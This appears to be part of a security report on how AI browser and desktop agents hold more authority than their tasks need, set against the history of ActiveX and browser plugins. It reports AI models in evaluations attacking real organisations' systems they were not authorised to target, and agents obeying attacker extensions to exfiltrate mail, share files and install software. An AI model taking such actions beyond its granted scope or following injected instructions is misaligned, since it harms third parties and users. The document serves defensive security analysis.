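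Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the developer, but called these figures guesses. They look too high because they assume 1,500 downloads a week, whereas The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 in total. The Hacker News also reported that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September, two days before releasing the harmful version, which fits poorly with Koi's warning about tools that earn trust over months. Postmark's notice does, however, describe the same backdoor.

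The update needed no new permission. The server already had the authority it needed to send mail for its users, and nothing restricted that authority to the recipients they had chosen.

Permissions also accumulate when everyone acts in good faith. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that some carry a user's approvals into later tasks and sessions, in one case by storing only the name of the approved tool. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found mechanisms for granting and checking an agent's permissions but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire.

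One reason is that extra permissions cause no visible trouble, while a missing one makes a task fail and somebody complains. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites figures from cloud computing and software development that fit this explanation. In one vendor's analysis, cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another study found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

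*CreepScope* (2026) measures this leftover authority, which it calls privilege creep, in replays of twelve scripted workflows. It counts one unit for each unneeded permission that remains available during each step of a task. An agent that received all of a task's permissions at the start averaged 26 units. One that received each permission only on demand averaged 13, all from permissions it kept after their last use, so removing the remaining excess required withdrawing each permission after use. Because the workflows were scripted, the numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate how much excess authority real agents hold.

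### Operators who are wrong about the environment

Anthropic regularly tests its models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of the environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that the models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

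On 21 July, OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and it found the incidents there. Its models had not needed to exploit a flaw to get out, because the connection was open. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it disclosed the incidents.

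The review covered the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but it missed some environments that were online. In August the company discovered more transcripts from environments with internet access and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. The operators had therefore been wrong about at least some of these environments for about six months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

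Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it attributed the attacks largely to the false description, which had led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It later put more of the blame on the models' tendency to disregard evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was a permitted target, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network.

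That assumption mistakes capabilities an agent can reach for ones it has been granted. The prompts did not correct it, because none of them listed the systems that the models were allowed to attack. The sentence about having no internet access described a boundary that someone else was supposed to have built, and could not itself block a connection.

The circumstances were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the misuse safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products. The company considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents. But any developer could make the same mistake about the network and wrongly believe that an agent's container is offline. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet before the evaluations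 and monitoring the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner.

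## Can other software use an agent's authority?

Other software can use an agent's authority without anyone's permission. A browser extension with no access to a user's mailbox may be able to send instructions to an agent that does have access. The agent is then a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. In several cases from 2026, the extension could send instructions through the channel meant for the user, so the attacker did not need to hide them in an email and hope that the model obeyed. Weizman calls this technique prompt forcing in *ThisBash Escape*, a November 2026 account for the security company Forever Security. Training a model to distrust web content does little against it, because the model receives the attacker's words as if they came from the user.

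Companies that sell security products found most of these flaws, and much of what outsiders know about the vendors' replies also comes from those companies.

### Trusting the page instead of the sender

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, accepts messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. In April 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, reported that the extension checked whether a message came from a claude.ai page, but not whose script on the page had sent it. Other extensions can add scripts that run as part of a web page, so Claude in Chrome could not distinguish their messages from Anthropic's.

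LayerX built an extension that declared no special permissions, only a script for claude.ai, and used it to give Claude instructions. The extension had no access of its own to Google Drive, GitHub or the user's email, but in LayerX's tests it got Claude to share a restricted Drive file with an outsider and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. Claude also summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

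Two other safeguards failed. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions but did not tie each approval to a particular action, so the attacking extension could supply the approval itself. Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing a company's files with outsiders, but it judged what a button did partly by the wording on the page, which the extension could change.

LayerX says it reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that an earlier report covered the same issue and that an upcoming release would remove the affected code. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the channel open but added an approval step in Claude's side panel, where a web page's scripts could not press the button. This step did not protect users who had chosen the "Act without asking" mode. LayerX also found a way to start a session that skipped approval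 for everyone else. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*, so this account is LayerX's.

Anthropic also limited what claude.ai could ask the extension to do. By July, the extension accepted only nine preset tasks from the site, which The Hacker News (2026) called "a real improvement". Clicking a particular page element started a task. Browsers record whether a person or a script made each click, but Manifold Security, another vendor, found that the extension never checked this. Any extension able to run a script on claude.ai could therefore start one of the nine tasks. OODA Loop's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Extensions Read Gmail, Calendar* reports that an attacker could use Manifold's findings to read Gmail messages, Google Docs and calendar entries.

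An attacker limited to nine tasks has much less power than one who can write any prompt. But Anthropic had restricted the requests without a reliable way to identify who was making them. According to TechRadar, Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May and received an acknowledgement the next day. Manifold found the relevant code unchanged eight updates later, in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July.

### BragJack and the trusted web page

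Like Anthropic, other vendors relied on a trusted page. In September 2026 Forever Security published BragJack, a set of demonstrations in which one extension attacked AI features in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains the design they share. Each product has a privileged component in the browser and a model on the vendor's servers. The component accepts commands only from one trusted page on the vendor's site, such as perplexity.ai for Comet and gemini.google.com for Chrome.

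An extension can change web pages but is not supposed to control the browser itself. The BragJack extension took over the trusted page and sent commands through it. This required two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. What the extension could do through the page depended on how much authority each vendor had given the component behind it. The table also shows which flaws received a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, and their severity scores out of 10.

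| Product | What the extension gained | CVE and severity | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | CVE-2026-0628, 8.8 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | None | $7,000 |
| Edge | Control of the agent | CVE-2026-55945, 4.2 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | None | $900 |
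| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | None | $600 |

The Chrome case shows that an attacker can gain significant access without controlling the agent. The extension could not direct Gemini to act on web pages, but it could use the browser component's access to files and the camera. In Comet, the extension gained both kinds of authority. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, has also warned that a privileged assistant might let attackers command the core of the browser.

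Google fixed its flaw in early January, in Chrome 143.0.7499.192, and Weizman described the flaw publicly in March. Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July, in version 150.0.4078.48. The evidence for the other three findings is Forever Security's account. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that the other vendors also paid bounties, which suggests they accepted the findings. Forever Security did not report any real attacks.

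### From the browser to the operating system

Weizman's November finding showed that an attacker could also reach an agent outside the browser. Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. Weizman discovered that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the site had no link to it. An extension that controlled the claude.ai page could therefore direct Claude Desktop, which runs outside the browser's sandbox.

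In the test, the extension asked Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but went ahead after the extension sent a reassuring message in the user's voice. Claude's requests for approval appeared on the web page, where the extension could answer them. Once installed, the package opened the computer's calculator, proving that the extension could get code to run on the machine. With Claude's permissions, the same access could have let an attacker steal files or install a backdoor.

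The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that the attack required the user to be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop with Dispatch turned on, and the computer to be awake with the application open. Weizman argues that an extension on a home computer could also reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, but the test used a single computer and did not demonstrate this. He says Forever Security has seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch enabled on its customers' work computers.

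Dispatch treated a login as proof of the user's intent. A login shows which account a request belongs to, but not that the account's owner made the request or wanted a command to run on a particular computer.

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. It says Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later but closed it as a duplicate of a problem Anthropic had already found. In October, Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch and was aiming for the end of that month. In early November, the researchers said the flaw was still exploitable. Dispatch was closed to new users, but its help page did not mention retirement and said some existing users "can keep using it for now". Weizman says two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but he does not report testing either.

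An extension can sometimes reach local tools without going through an agent. Unlike the stdio servers that Comet could start, some MCP servers listen on a local network port. Unless they check who is calling, any program that can reach the port can use their tools. In April 2025 the security company ExtensionTotal demonstrated this with an extension that connected to an MCP server running on the same machine as the browser. The server made no such check, so the extension could call its tools, including ones that gave access to the user's files.

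The browser's sandbox failed again, this time because a program outside it answered any caller. No model took part, so nothing checked for odd requests or required approval. No single vendor could issue a fix, because each server's author decides whether the server checks its callers. The authority at risk depends on the server. One that reports the weather gives an attacker almost nothing, but one that can write files may give them control of the user's account on the machine.

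### Web pages that work through the agent

An attacker may be able to use an agent's authority through a web page, without an extension. Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven products to see whether a web page could use an agent to get around the same-origin rule, which keeps one site's scripts away from another site's data. They ran the experiments in late January and early February 2026 and presented the paper, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, at a workshop in April.

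The researchers built simple test pages about a person named Alice. One page said that she liked cats. It also contained a frame, which is a second page embedded in the first. The frame came from a different site and said that Alice liked horses. If an agent looking at the outer page answered that Alice liked horses, it had read across the boundary between the sites. Other tests covered open tabs, passwords and text entry. Because agents do not always behave the same way, the researchers repeated each failed request at least three times and counted a single success as a yes.

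| Agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
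| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

An agent that can read one site's data and type into another site's page can carry information between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this with Atlas in Agent Mode. When asked to summarise a page, the agent included the contents of a frame from another site and entered the summary into a form that sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with a frame stealing data from the page around it. The researchers worry more about the reverse attack because a malicious advert could use it, while sites often prevent other pages from embedding their private content, which limits the first attack.

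Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet had the access needed for the same theft, but the researchers found no prompt injection that worked on them. In these products, the protection between sites that the browser normally enforces depended instead on the model not following a malicious page's instructions.

Some agents had other powers that would make a successful attack worse. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome could read passwords shown on screen as dots. Claude in Chrome was the only product that ran new scripts inside web pages, including in frames from other sites. In one demonstration, it followed instructions in a frame and altered the surrounding page, though only after the user confirmed. The researchers had switched on its "Act without asking" mode for the tests. On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against using it.

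Atlas, Gemini and Comet also carried information from earlier chats into later ones, which creates a risk even without prompt injection. If an agent summarises a fake banking site that gives a false telephone number, it might repeat that number when the user later asks for the bank's. The researchers describe this as a possible attack but did not test this example.

The study is better evidence of what the agents' designs permit than of how often an attack would succeed. In the test behind the table's last column, the user explicitly told the agent to take any action the page specified. An attacker would have a much harder time fooling an agent without that instruction. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack. That description of the report is fair, but the design problem remains because other researchers keep finding injections that work.

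The University of Washington reports that Perplexity also declined the report and that Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, while Roesner described good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, but the paper identifies Microsoft's Copilot as the only tested agent that freely read tabs from other sites.

Later work supports the main finding. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) built a benchmark for such violations and found them frequently in current products. Google has also written that a compromised agent free to act on any site can in effect bypass Site Isolation, which keeps websites separate from one another in Chrome.

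### Does it matter if the attacker is already inside?

Perplexity objected that SquareX's demonstration required someone to install a malicious extension first. A vendor could say the same about every extension attack described here.

Such extensions are common enough to make this a weak defence. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, August 2026) describes a group of Chrome and Edge extensions that stole saved logins. *Sneaky malware can force rogue extensions onto Chrome and Edge* (Cubbins, September 2026) describes malware that installs extensions without the user's consent. An attacker can also compromise an update to a legitimate extension or exploit a flaw in one.

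The objection still has some force. The extensions Cubbins describes stole passwords without help from an AI agent, so their victims were in serious trouble anyway. To judge an agent's contribution, it helps to compare what the extension could reach alone, R₀, with what it could reach when the agent was present, R₁:

added reach = R₁ − R₀

This difference may be small in the BragJack attacks on Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, because an extension allowed to change every page the user visits can already read webmail and act in logged-in accounts. The agent mainly saves the attacker from writing separate code for each site.

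The difference is much larger for the flaws that LayerX and Manifold found. An extension limited to claude.ai could read the user's conversations there, but it could reach Gmail or Google Drive only through Claude. LayerX argues that such an extension would probably pass a store's review because its permissions are so limited. A reviewer who examined only those permissions would have no reason to expect it to read the user's mail.

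Dispatch and the unauthenticated MCP server let an extension act outside the browser, as did BragJack in Chrome and Comet. An extension's permission to change web pages does not include permission to install software or switch on a camera. In these cases, the agent or its tools turned a serious compromise of the browser into a compromise of the computer.

Other attacks need no malicious extension, so the objection does not apply to them. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the security company Koi found that a website alone could send prompts to Claude's extension, and that Anthropic then patched the flaw. At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Zenity Labs, part of another vendor, used ordinary content to make five browser agents act against their users. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar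 invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, distinguishes bugs that vendors can fix from the authority an agent has while it works. For example, checking the sender would have stopped LayerX's extension, but Claude would still have had access to the user's mail. Anyone who found another way to instruct Claude would have had that access too.

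## Why did browser plugins fail as a security design?

Browser makers had the same problem with plugins that Anthropic later had with its Chrome extension. They could fix a faulty plugin, but most plugins still ran with the user's full privileges. The clearest example is ActiveX, which arrived with Internet Explorer 3.0 in 1996. Microsoft repeatedly added safeguards to ActiveX without reducing those privileges.

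### How a web page ran a control

An ActiveX control is a small program that a web page can run, for example to display a ticker of share prices. The page identifies the control by a long number, the class ID, and usually gives an address for downloading it. In *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that tracked security flaws, describes how Internet Explorer loaded the control. The browser looked for the class ID in the Windows registry, where the system records its settings and installed components. If the control was already there, the browser ran it. If not, it downloaded the file, checked its digital signature, installed the control and ran it.

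A control written in native machine code could do anything the user could do, and Windows could not restrict it from outside. A share ticker, for example, only needed to fetch prices and draw them in a small rectangle, but it got access to every file and program the user could reach. The access it didn't need therefore covered almost the whole computer. It also had no manifest, so even a cautious user could not look up what its author thought it needed.

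O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* explains that the browser verified a control's signature only during the download and treated any control already on the disk as safe. Once one person had installed a control, everyone else who used that computer could use it too, and any web page could try to load it.

### Exploder and the accountability defence

Microsoft called its signature system Authenticode. A software publisher obtained a certificate from a company such as VeriSign and used it to sign the control. The signature let the browser confirm who had published the file and that nobody had altered it since it was signed. It did not show that the control was safe, and Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) acknowledged that Authenticode did not check software for bugs or malicious intent.

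Microsoft published that document because of Fred McLain, a Seattle-area programmer. In June 1996 he posted a control named Exploder, which waited ten seconds, then shut down Windows 95 and switched off computers that had the right power management. By late August he had signed it with a personal certificate from VeriSign.

Microsoft defended its design by arguing that publishers could be held accountable. Anyone who downloaded Exploder had proof of who had published it, and could complain to him or, in an extreme case, take action against him. Internet Explorer also refused unsigned code by default, whereas Netscape Navigator 3.0 did not check plugins for signatures. Microsoft expected accountable publishers to produce software as trustworthy as the boxed products in shops.

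Microsoft and VeriSign accused McLain of breaking the pledge that publishers made when they obtained a certificate. After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked his certificate, the first it had revoked without the holder's permission. But Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check with VeriSign whether a certificate was still valid, so Exploder could still run on users' computers and turn them off. Microsoft soon released version 3.0.1, which could check if the user's security settings enabled it to do so.

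VeriSign identified McLain and withdrew his certificate, and supporters of ActiveX thought this showed the system working. However, McLain had published the control openly and made its effect obvious. O'Reilly points out that a control could erase the evidence of its origin, or do damage that nobody would notice, such as recording through the computer's microphone. Internet Explorer kept no detailed log of the controls it had run. A victim who did trace the damage to a publisher would still have to find a court with jurisdiction and pay for a lawsuit, perhaps against a group that had already disbanded.

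Accountability probably deterred established companies, which had reputations and money to lose, but it did not limit the harm from publishers who had neither, or from honest publishers who made mistakes.

### The Quicken demonstration

On 28 January 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a group of hackers from Hamburg, showed on German television how an ActiveX control could steal money. *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* (Weber-Wulff, 1997) summarises a newspaper report of the broadcast. The control searched the computer for Quicken, a personal finance program, and added a payment to the list of transfers waiting to go to the bank. The thieves didn't need the victim's PIN or single-use transaction number, because the victim entered both as usual the next time they sent the list, and the bank carried out every transfer on it.

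Ng (2000) adds in *ActiveX Controls* that the control sent account numbers and passwords to another computer, but the reports from 1997 do not mention this.

The control was unsigned, so Internet Explorer's default settings would have blocked it. Wingfield (1997), in *ActiveX used as hacking tool*, noted that people could easily accept an unsigned control out of laziness or frustration with the warnings. Cornelius Willis, a product manager at Microsoft, said the lesson was that "you cannot take candy from strangers". Following his advice would have stopped this attack, but a signature would only have identified whose control it was. A signed control could have altered Quicken's list just as easily.

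Quicken was a confused deputy because it passed on an order from a program that had no authority over the bank account. The victim's codes approved a whole batch of payments rather than particular ones, much as Claude's confirmations in LayerX's attack were not tied to particular actions. Weber-Wulff and her class at a technical college in Berlin discussed having banks require a separate code for each transfer, but banks sent out only fifty codes at a time, and many small companies paid their bills in batches.

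### Controls that their developers marked as safe

Even a control from an honest publisher could be dangerous if a hostile web page sent it commands. Microsoft's guidance for developers (1996) gave the example of Microsoft Word, which is safe when its user operates it but can delete the user's files if a malicious script operates it.

Microsoft therefore asked developers to vouch for the safety of their own controls. A developer could mark a control "safe for scripting", promising that no script could use it to do harm, whatever commands the script sent and in whatever order. With a second mark, the developer promised that the control would also do no harm whatever data a page supplied when starting it. At the medium security setting, the browser warned the user before letting an untrusted page script an unmarked control, but gave no such warning for a marked one.

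The guidance said that a developer could set the mark dishonestly, but that a malicious one had no need to, since the control could do the damage directly. That is true, but an honest developer could also be wrong, and the promise was very hard to verify because it covered every possible sequence of commands. Developers also had a reason to be optimistic, since customers would see warnings if a control was unmarked.

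Outsiders could not always tell which controls were declared safe. A developer could write code for the browser to run at each check instead of using a fixed registry entry. The result could depend on anything, and the CERT workshop's report gives the example of a control that can run only on Tuesdays.

Microsoft mistakenly marked one of its own controls "safe for scripting". The control, scriptlet.typelib, came with Internet Explorer 4.0 and 5.0 and was a developer tool that could create and change files. Because of the mark, any web page could use it to write files on a visitor's computer without a warning. Georgi Guninski, an independent consultant, reported the mistake, and Microsoft (1999) released a patch on 31 August that removed the mark.

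Virus writers used the scriptlet.typelib control even after a patch was available. Outlook Express displayed formatted email with Internet Explorer's code, so a script in a message could call the control as soon as somebody viewed the message. A virus called kak spread this way without an attachment. CERT Coordination Center's *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* (2000) says that reports of kak began arriving in late February 2000, six months after the patch. According to Virus Bulletin magazine figures cited in Kaspersky Lab's *Script Viruses Approaching* (2000), kak accounted for 17.9% of recorded virus incidents that April. An online shop sent it to more than 50,000 subscribers.

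Kaspersky Lab, which was promoting a product against such viruses, considered kak "rather harmless" but expected destructive variants. A signature check could not have helped, because the control was already on the victims' computers and had come from a company they trusted. The patch restored the warning but left the control able to write files, so a user who clicked through the warning was as exposed as before.

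### The kill bit

The same patch dealt more severely with another wrongly marked control, Eyedog, which could reveal details about the computer and also had a flaw that exposed it to attack. Microsoft set Eyedog's kill bit, a registry value that tells Internet Explorer never to load the control with a particular class ID. Microsoft's *Managing ActiveX Control Loading* gives the setting's technical name as `COMPAT_EVIL_DONT_LOAD`. No browser security setting could override the kill bit, and it stayed in force even if someone reinstalled the control.

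The kill bit made up for a weakness in signatures. When a publisher fixed a flawed control, it could not recall the old version, which still carried a valid signature. An attacker could offer the old version to people who trusted the publisher, but the browser would not load it if the kill bit was set.

The kill bit thus gave Microsoft a form of central revocation through its regular updates. In August 2008 it blocked controls from HP and Aurigma this way, as The Register's *Microsoft ramps up vuln ActiveX controls cull* (2008) reports. In eWeek's *Microsoft Will Kill ActiveX Controls*, a spokesman said the company would do the same for any developer who asked.

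Revocation had practical limits. Microsoft's *The Kill-Bit FAQ* (2008) warned that other applications could load controls without checking the kill bit. The flaw could also be in a separate file that the control relied on, and if an attacker restored the old version of that file, even the repaired control could use it. Blocking a control also sometimes broke legitimate software. Microsoft (2008) found in testing that one kill bit partly disabled Remote Assistance, a Windows program for helping someone at a distance, and looked for a way to restrict that control to specific applications instead.

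At the 2009 Black Hat conference, researchers from IBM and iDefense said they had counted slightly over 100 controls that Microsoft had blocked without completely fixing. They had also found a way around the block. Internet News' *Black Hat* (2009) reports that Microsoft hurried out an update the day before the researchers released their tool, and that the update broke one researcher's demonstration. Mike Reavey of Microsoft agreed that flaws should be fixed in the code itself.

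A larger problem was that the kill bit worked only after somebody had recognised a danger. When attackers exploited one control, Microsoft found that Internet Explorer could load 45 of the control's interfaces that had no known use in the browser. The company had already disabled them in Windows Vista but not in earlier versions, according to a statement reposted in *Questions about Timing and Microsoft Security Advisory*. Under least privilege, the browser could not have loaded any of them until someone showed a need.

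### What the CERT workshop concluded

In August 2000, twenty invited experts, including people from Microsoft, AT&T Labs and the National Security Agency, met in Pittsburgh to discuss ActiveX. Their report said that a decision to install software should ideally depend on what the software could do. Users had no good way to judge this for an ActiveX control, so they had to rely on where it appeared to come from. This was a poor guide to safety, because trusted publishers sometimes released unsafe controls, and some safe controls came from publishers the user had never heard of.

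The participants also thought critics were worrying about the wrong attackers. They knew of very few deliberately hostile controls like Exploder, and considered Authenticode about as good a protection against them as could reasonably be expected. They were much more concerned that attackers would misuse legitimate controls, as happened with kak. An appendix to the report lists more than thirty vulnerabilities, most of them in controls that were or had once been marked "safe for scripting". One speaker had examined three Windows computers and found between 46 and 66 controls with that mark on each.

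In their report, the experts advised "risk management" instead of "risk avoidance", which would have meant giving up ActiveX. ActiveX controls could use parts of the computer that a sandboxed program could not reach, developers could reuse them in many applications, and for many organisations they were the cheapest way to get a function they needed. Some environments already depended on them. To manage the risk, administrators could keep a list of approved controls, make browsers download controls only from an internal server, and have a review board sign each one. The experts also said developers should give a control only the functions its task required.

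This advice was sensible for an organisation with the staff to follow it, but people who ran their own computers were in a worse position. Internet Explorer sorted websites into zones, each with 106 security settings. According to the report, choosing "prompt" was often ineffective because users could not tell which answer was safe.

The report also describes an arrangement much closer to the experts' ideal. Java applets were small browser programs that ran on a virtual machine, a layer of software between the applet and the computer. In Microsoft's version, a publisher could list an applet's required permissions in its signature, as later extensions did in their manifests. The virtual machine compared the list with the user's policy and stopped the applet if it tried anything else. An ActiveX control in machine code could not be restricted this way because it had no such layer between it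 and Windows. O'Reilly adds that one such control on a page made the restrictions on any Java there irrelevant.

Seltzer (2005), in *The Lame Blame of ActiveX*, argued that the alarm over ActiveX was exaggerated, because a control was no more dangerous than any other downloaded program and at least came with a signature and a warning. He believed Internet Explorer had had no more than ten significant ActiveX flaws. His comparison holds for installation, but afterwards any web page could try to start a control and send it commands, whereas an ordinary program waits for its user to start it. His count also looks low beside the workshop's list, although many of the flaws listed were minor and he counted only significant ones.

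### Click-to-play and sandboxes

Other browsers ran plugins through NPAPI, an interface Netscape designed in the 1990s that let Java, Adobe Flash, Microsoft's Silverlight and many smaller plugins run native code in the browser. Until 2013, Firefox loaded any plugin a website requested, according to Mozilla's *Putting Users in Control of Plugins* (2013). An attacker who knew of a flaw in a plugin therefore only had to get people to visit a page.

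Browser makers first tried click-to-play, which asked the user before running a plugin. The browser showed an empty box in place of the plugin's content and ran the plugin only if the user clicked. Krebs on Security (2013) recommended click-to-play as a simple defence against malicious sites, since it kept the plugin available without letting every page start it.

When Mozilla tested a prototype that asked users to approve plugins, many participants did not understand what a plugin was. Some were confused or annoyed, especially when they had to approve plugins repeatedly on the same site. Mozilla's *Plugin Activation in Firefox* explains that the company changed the feature to ask once per site. This was less tiresome, but an attacker who compromised an approved site could then use the plugin without another click from the user.

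Mozilla also exempted the current version of Flash because so many sites used it, often in invisible elements that nobody could click on, that blocking it would have confused most people. The exemption made sense for usability, but it left the most widely used plugin running without a prompt.

Sandboxes restricted what a running plugin could do. Java applets had one from the start, and Google later put Chrome's built-in copy of Flash in one. Unlike a prompt, a sandbox limits the damage even when the user clicks on the wrong thing. But the CERT workshop had noted that sandboxes were hard to build correctly, citing recent flaws in Netscape's Java code. Developers also wanted to do things that the sandbox forbade. By 1996 Sun and Netscape were already planning to let signed Java applets run outside it, where they posed much the same risk as ActiveX controls.

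### Removal and replacement

In September 2013 Google announced that Chrome would drop NPAPI. *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) called the interface a leading cause of crashes and security incidents, though without giving its share of either. Google's case also rested on falling use. Schuh (2014), in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, published the share of Chrome users who launched each of the most popular plugins in a month. The plugins that lost the most users come first:

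| Plugin | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Java | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Silverlight | 15% | 13.3% | 11% |
| Facebook Video | 6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% |

Chrome started blocking most NPAPI plugins by default in January 2014, but it temporarily exempted popular ones such as Unity and Google Earth. These exempted plugins therefore probably declined steeply more because developers and users moved away than because of the new prompts.

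Google then removed the interface in steps, giving the remaining users time to adapt. It ended the exemptions in January 2015 and switched NPAPI off by default that April. Under Schuh's timetable, businesses and advanced users could turn it back on until September 2015, when Google would remove it permanently. Microsoft's Edge browser launched in July 2015 without support for the old plugins. Firefox dropped them in version 52, released in March 2017, again with an exception for Flash.

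Flash took longer to phase out because so much of the web relied on it. In 2014, 80% of desktop Chrome users visited a page with Flash each day. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* put the figure at 17% by July 2017, when Adobe announced that it would end support, and Slashdot's *End of Flash?* put it below 8% by early 2018. Adobe stopped supporting Flash Player on 31 December 2020. It began blocking Flash content from running in the player on 12 January 2021 (Adobe, 2021).

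Browser makers could do this because websites no longer needed plugins for most of what they did. Mozilla's *NPAPI Plugins in Firefox* (2015) lists streaming video, advanced graphics, games and clipboard access among the functions that browsers had come to provide through their own standard interfaces. In terms of the four sets, these interfaces brought the grant closer to the need, because they give a site much less authority than a plugin had. For example, a site that wants to make a video call can ask the browser for the camera and microphone, and granting the request does not let the site read the user's files.

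Adobe explained the end of Flash the same way, telling Krebs on Security (2017) that browser vendors were building in what plugins had once provided. Flash's history supports this explanation. Its makers patched it for years, Google sandboxed it, and browsers eventually required users' permission to run it, but nobody could remove it until sites had an alternative.

Sites also had reasons besides security to switch. Most mobile devices could not run plugins, so a company that wanted visitors on phones had to use the standard interfaces. According to Google, these were also faster and used less power than Flash. Prompts may have given the remaining sites another reason to abandon Flash, since Chrome began requiring permission to run it in late 2016. The usage figures don't show how much each cause contributed, but they suggest that sandboxes and prompts were mostly stopgaps, and that plugins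 stopped being a major problem only when websites no longer needed them.

Standard web interfaces did not fully replace plugins, because some applications still needed to reach programs on the user's computer. Google created native messaging for these applications, as eWeek reported, and recommended it to developers who were giving up NPAPI. Mozilla advised sites with unusual needs to write a Firefox add-on. Both companies had moved the remaining capabilities of plugins into browser extensions, including native messaging, which Claude Desktop later set up in seven browsers without asking.

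## What did extension permissions fix, and what did they miss?

Early Firefox extensions had the same weakness as plugins. They ran with all the user's privileges, so they could read or write any file and start other programs, and a website that exploited a bug in an extension could do the same. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than the full set of privileges. But Firefox's developers could not easily have removed the unneeded privileges, because 76% of the extensions used interfaces more powerful than their work required. The paper proposed a new extension system, which Google adopted for Chrome.

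### The design Chrome adopted

With extension permissions, developers list in the extension's manifest the browser functions and websites it needs, and the browser refuses everything else. The Chromium Blog post *Security in Depth* (2009) gave the example of Gmail Checker, which asked only to interact with Gmail. An attacker who took it over could not use it to get into the user's bank account.

The browser also divides each extension into two parts. Content scripts can read and change the web pages they run in, but have few other privileges. A background page holds most of the extension's privileges and has no direct contact with web pages. The two parts communicate by sending messages. An attacker who gains control of a content script doesn't automatically gain the rest of the extension's privileges.

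Content scripts also run in what Chrome's developers call an isolated world. A content script and the page's own scripts work on the same page, but neither can access the other's variables or functions. This makes it hard for a hostile page to tamper with the extension's code.

Barth, who wrote the post, explained that these protections were for "benign-but-buggy" extensions. Google relied mainly on its extension gallery to protect against malicious ones. It expected bad extensions to earn poor reputations there, and it could remove any it discovered. Barth acknowledged that malicious extensions were hard to recognise by their behaviour. An extension that records passwords and sends them to a server might be stealing them, but some well-intentioned extensions do the same thing.

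### How well it protected buggy extensions

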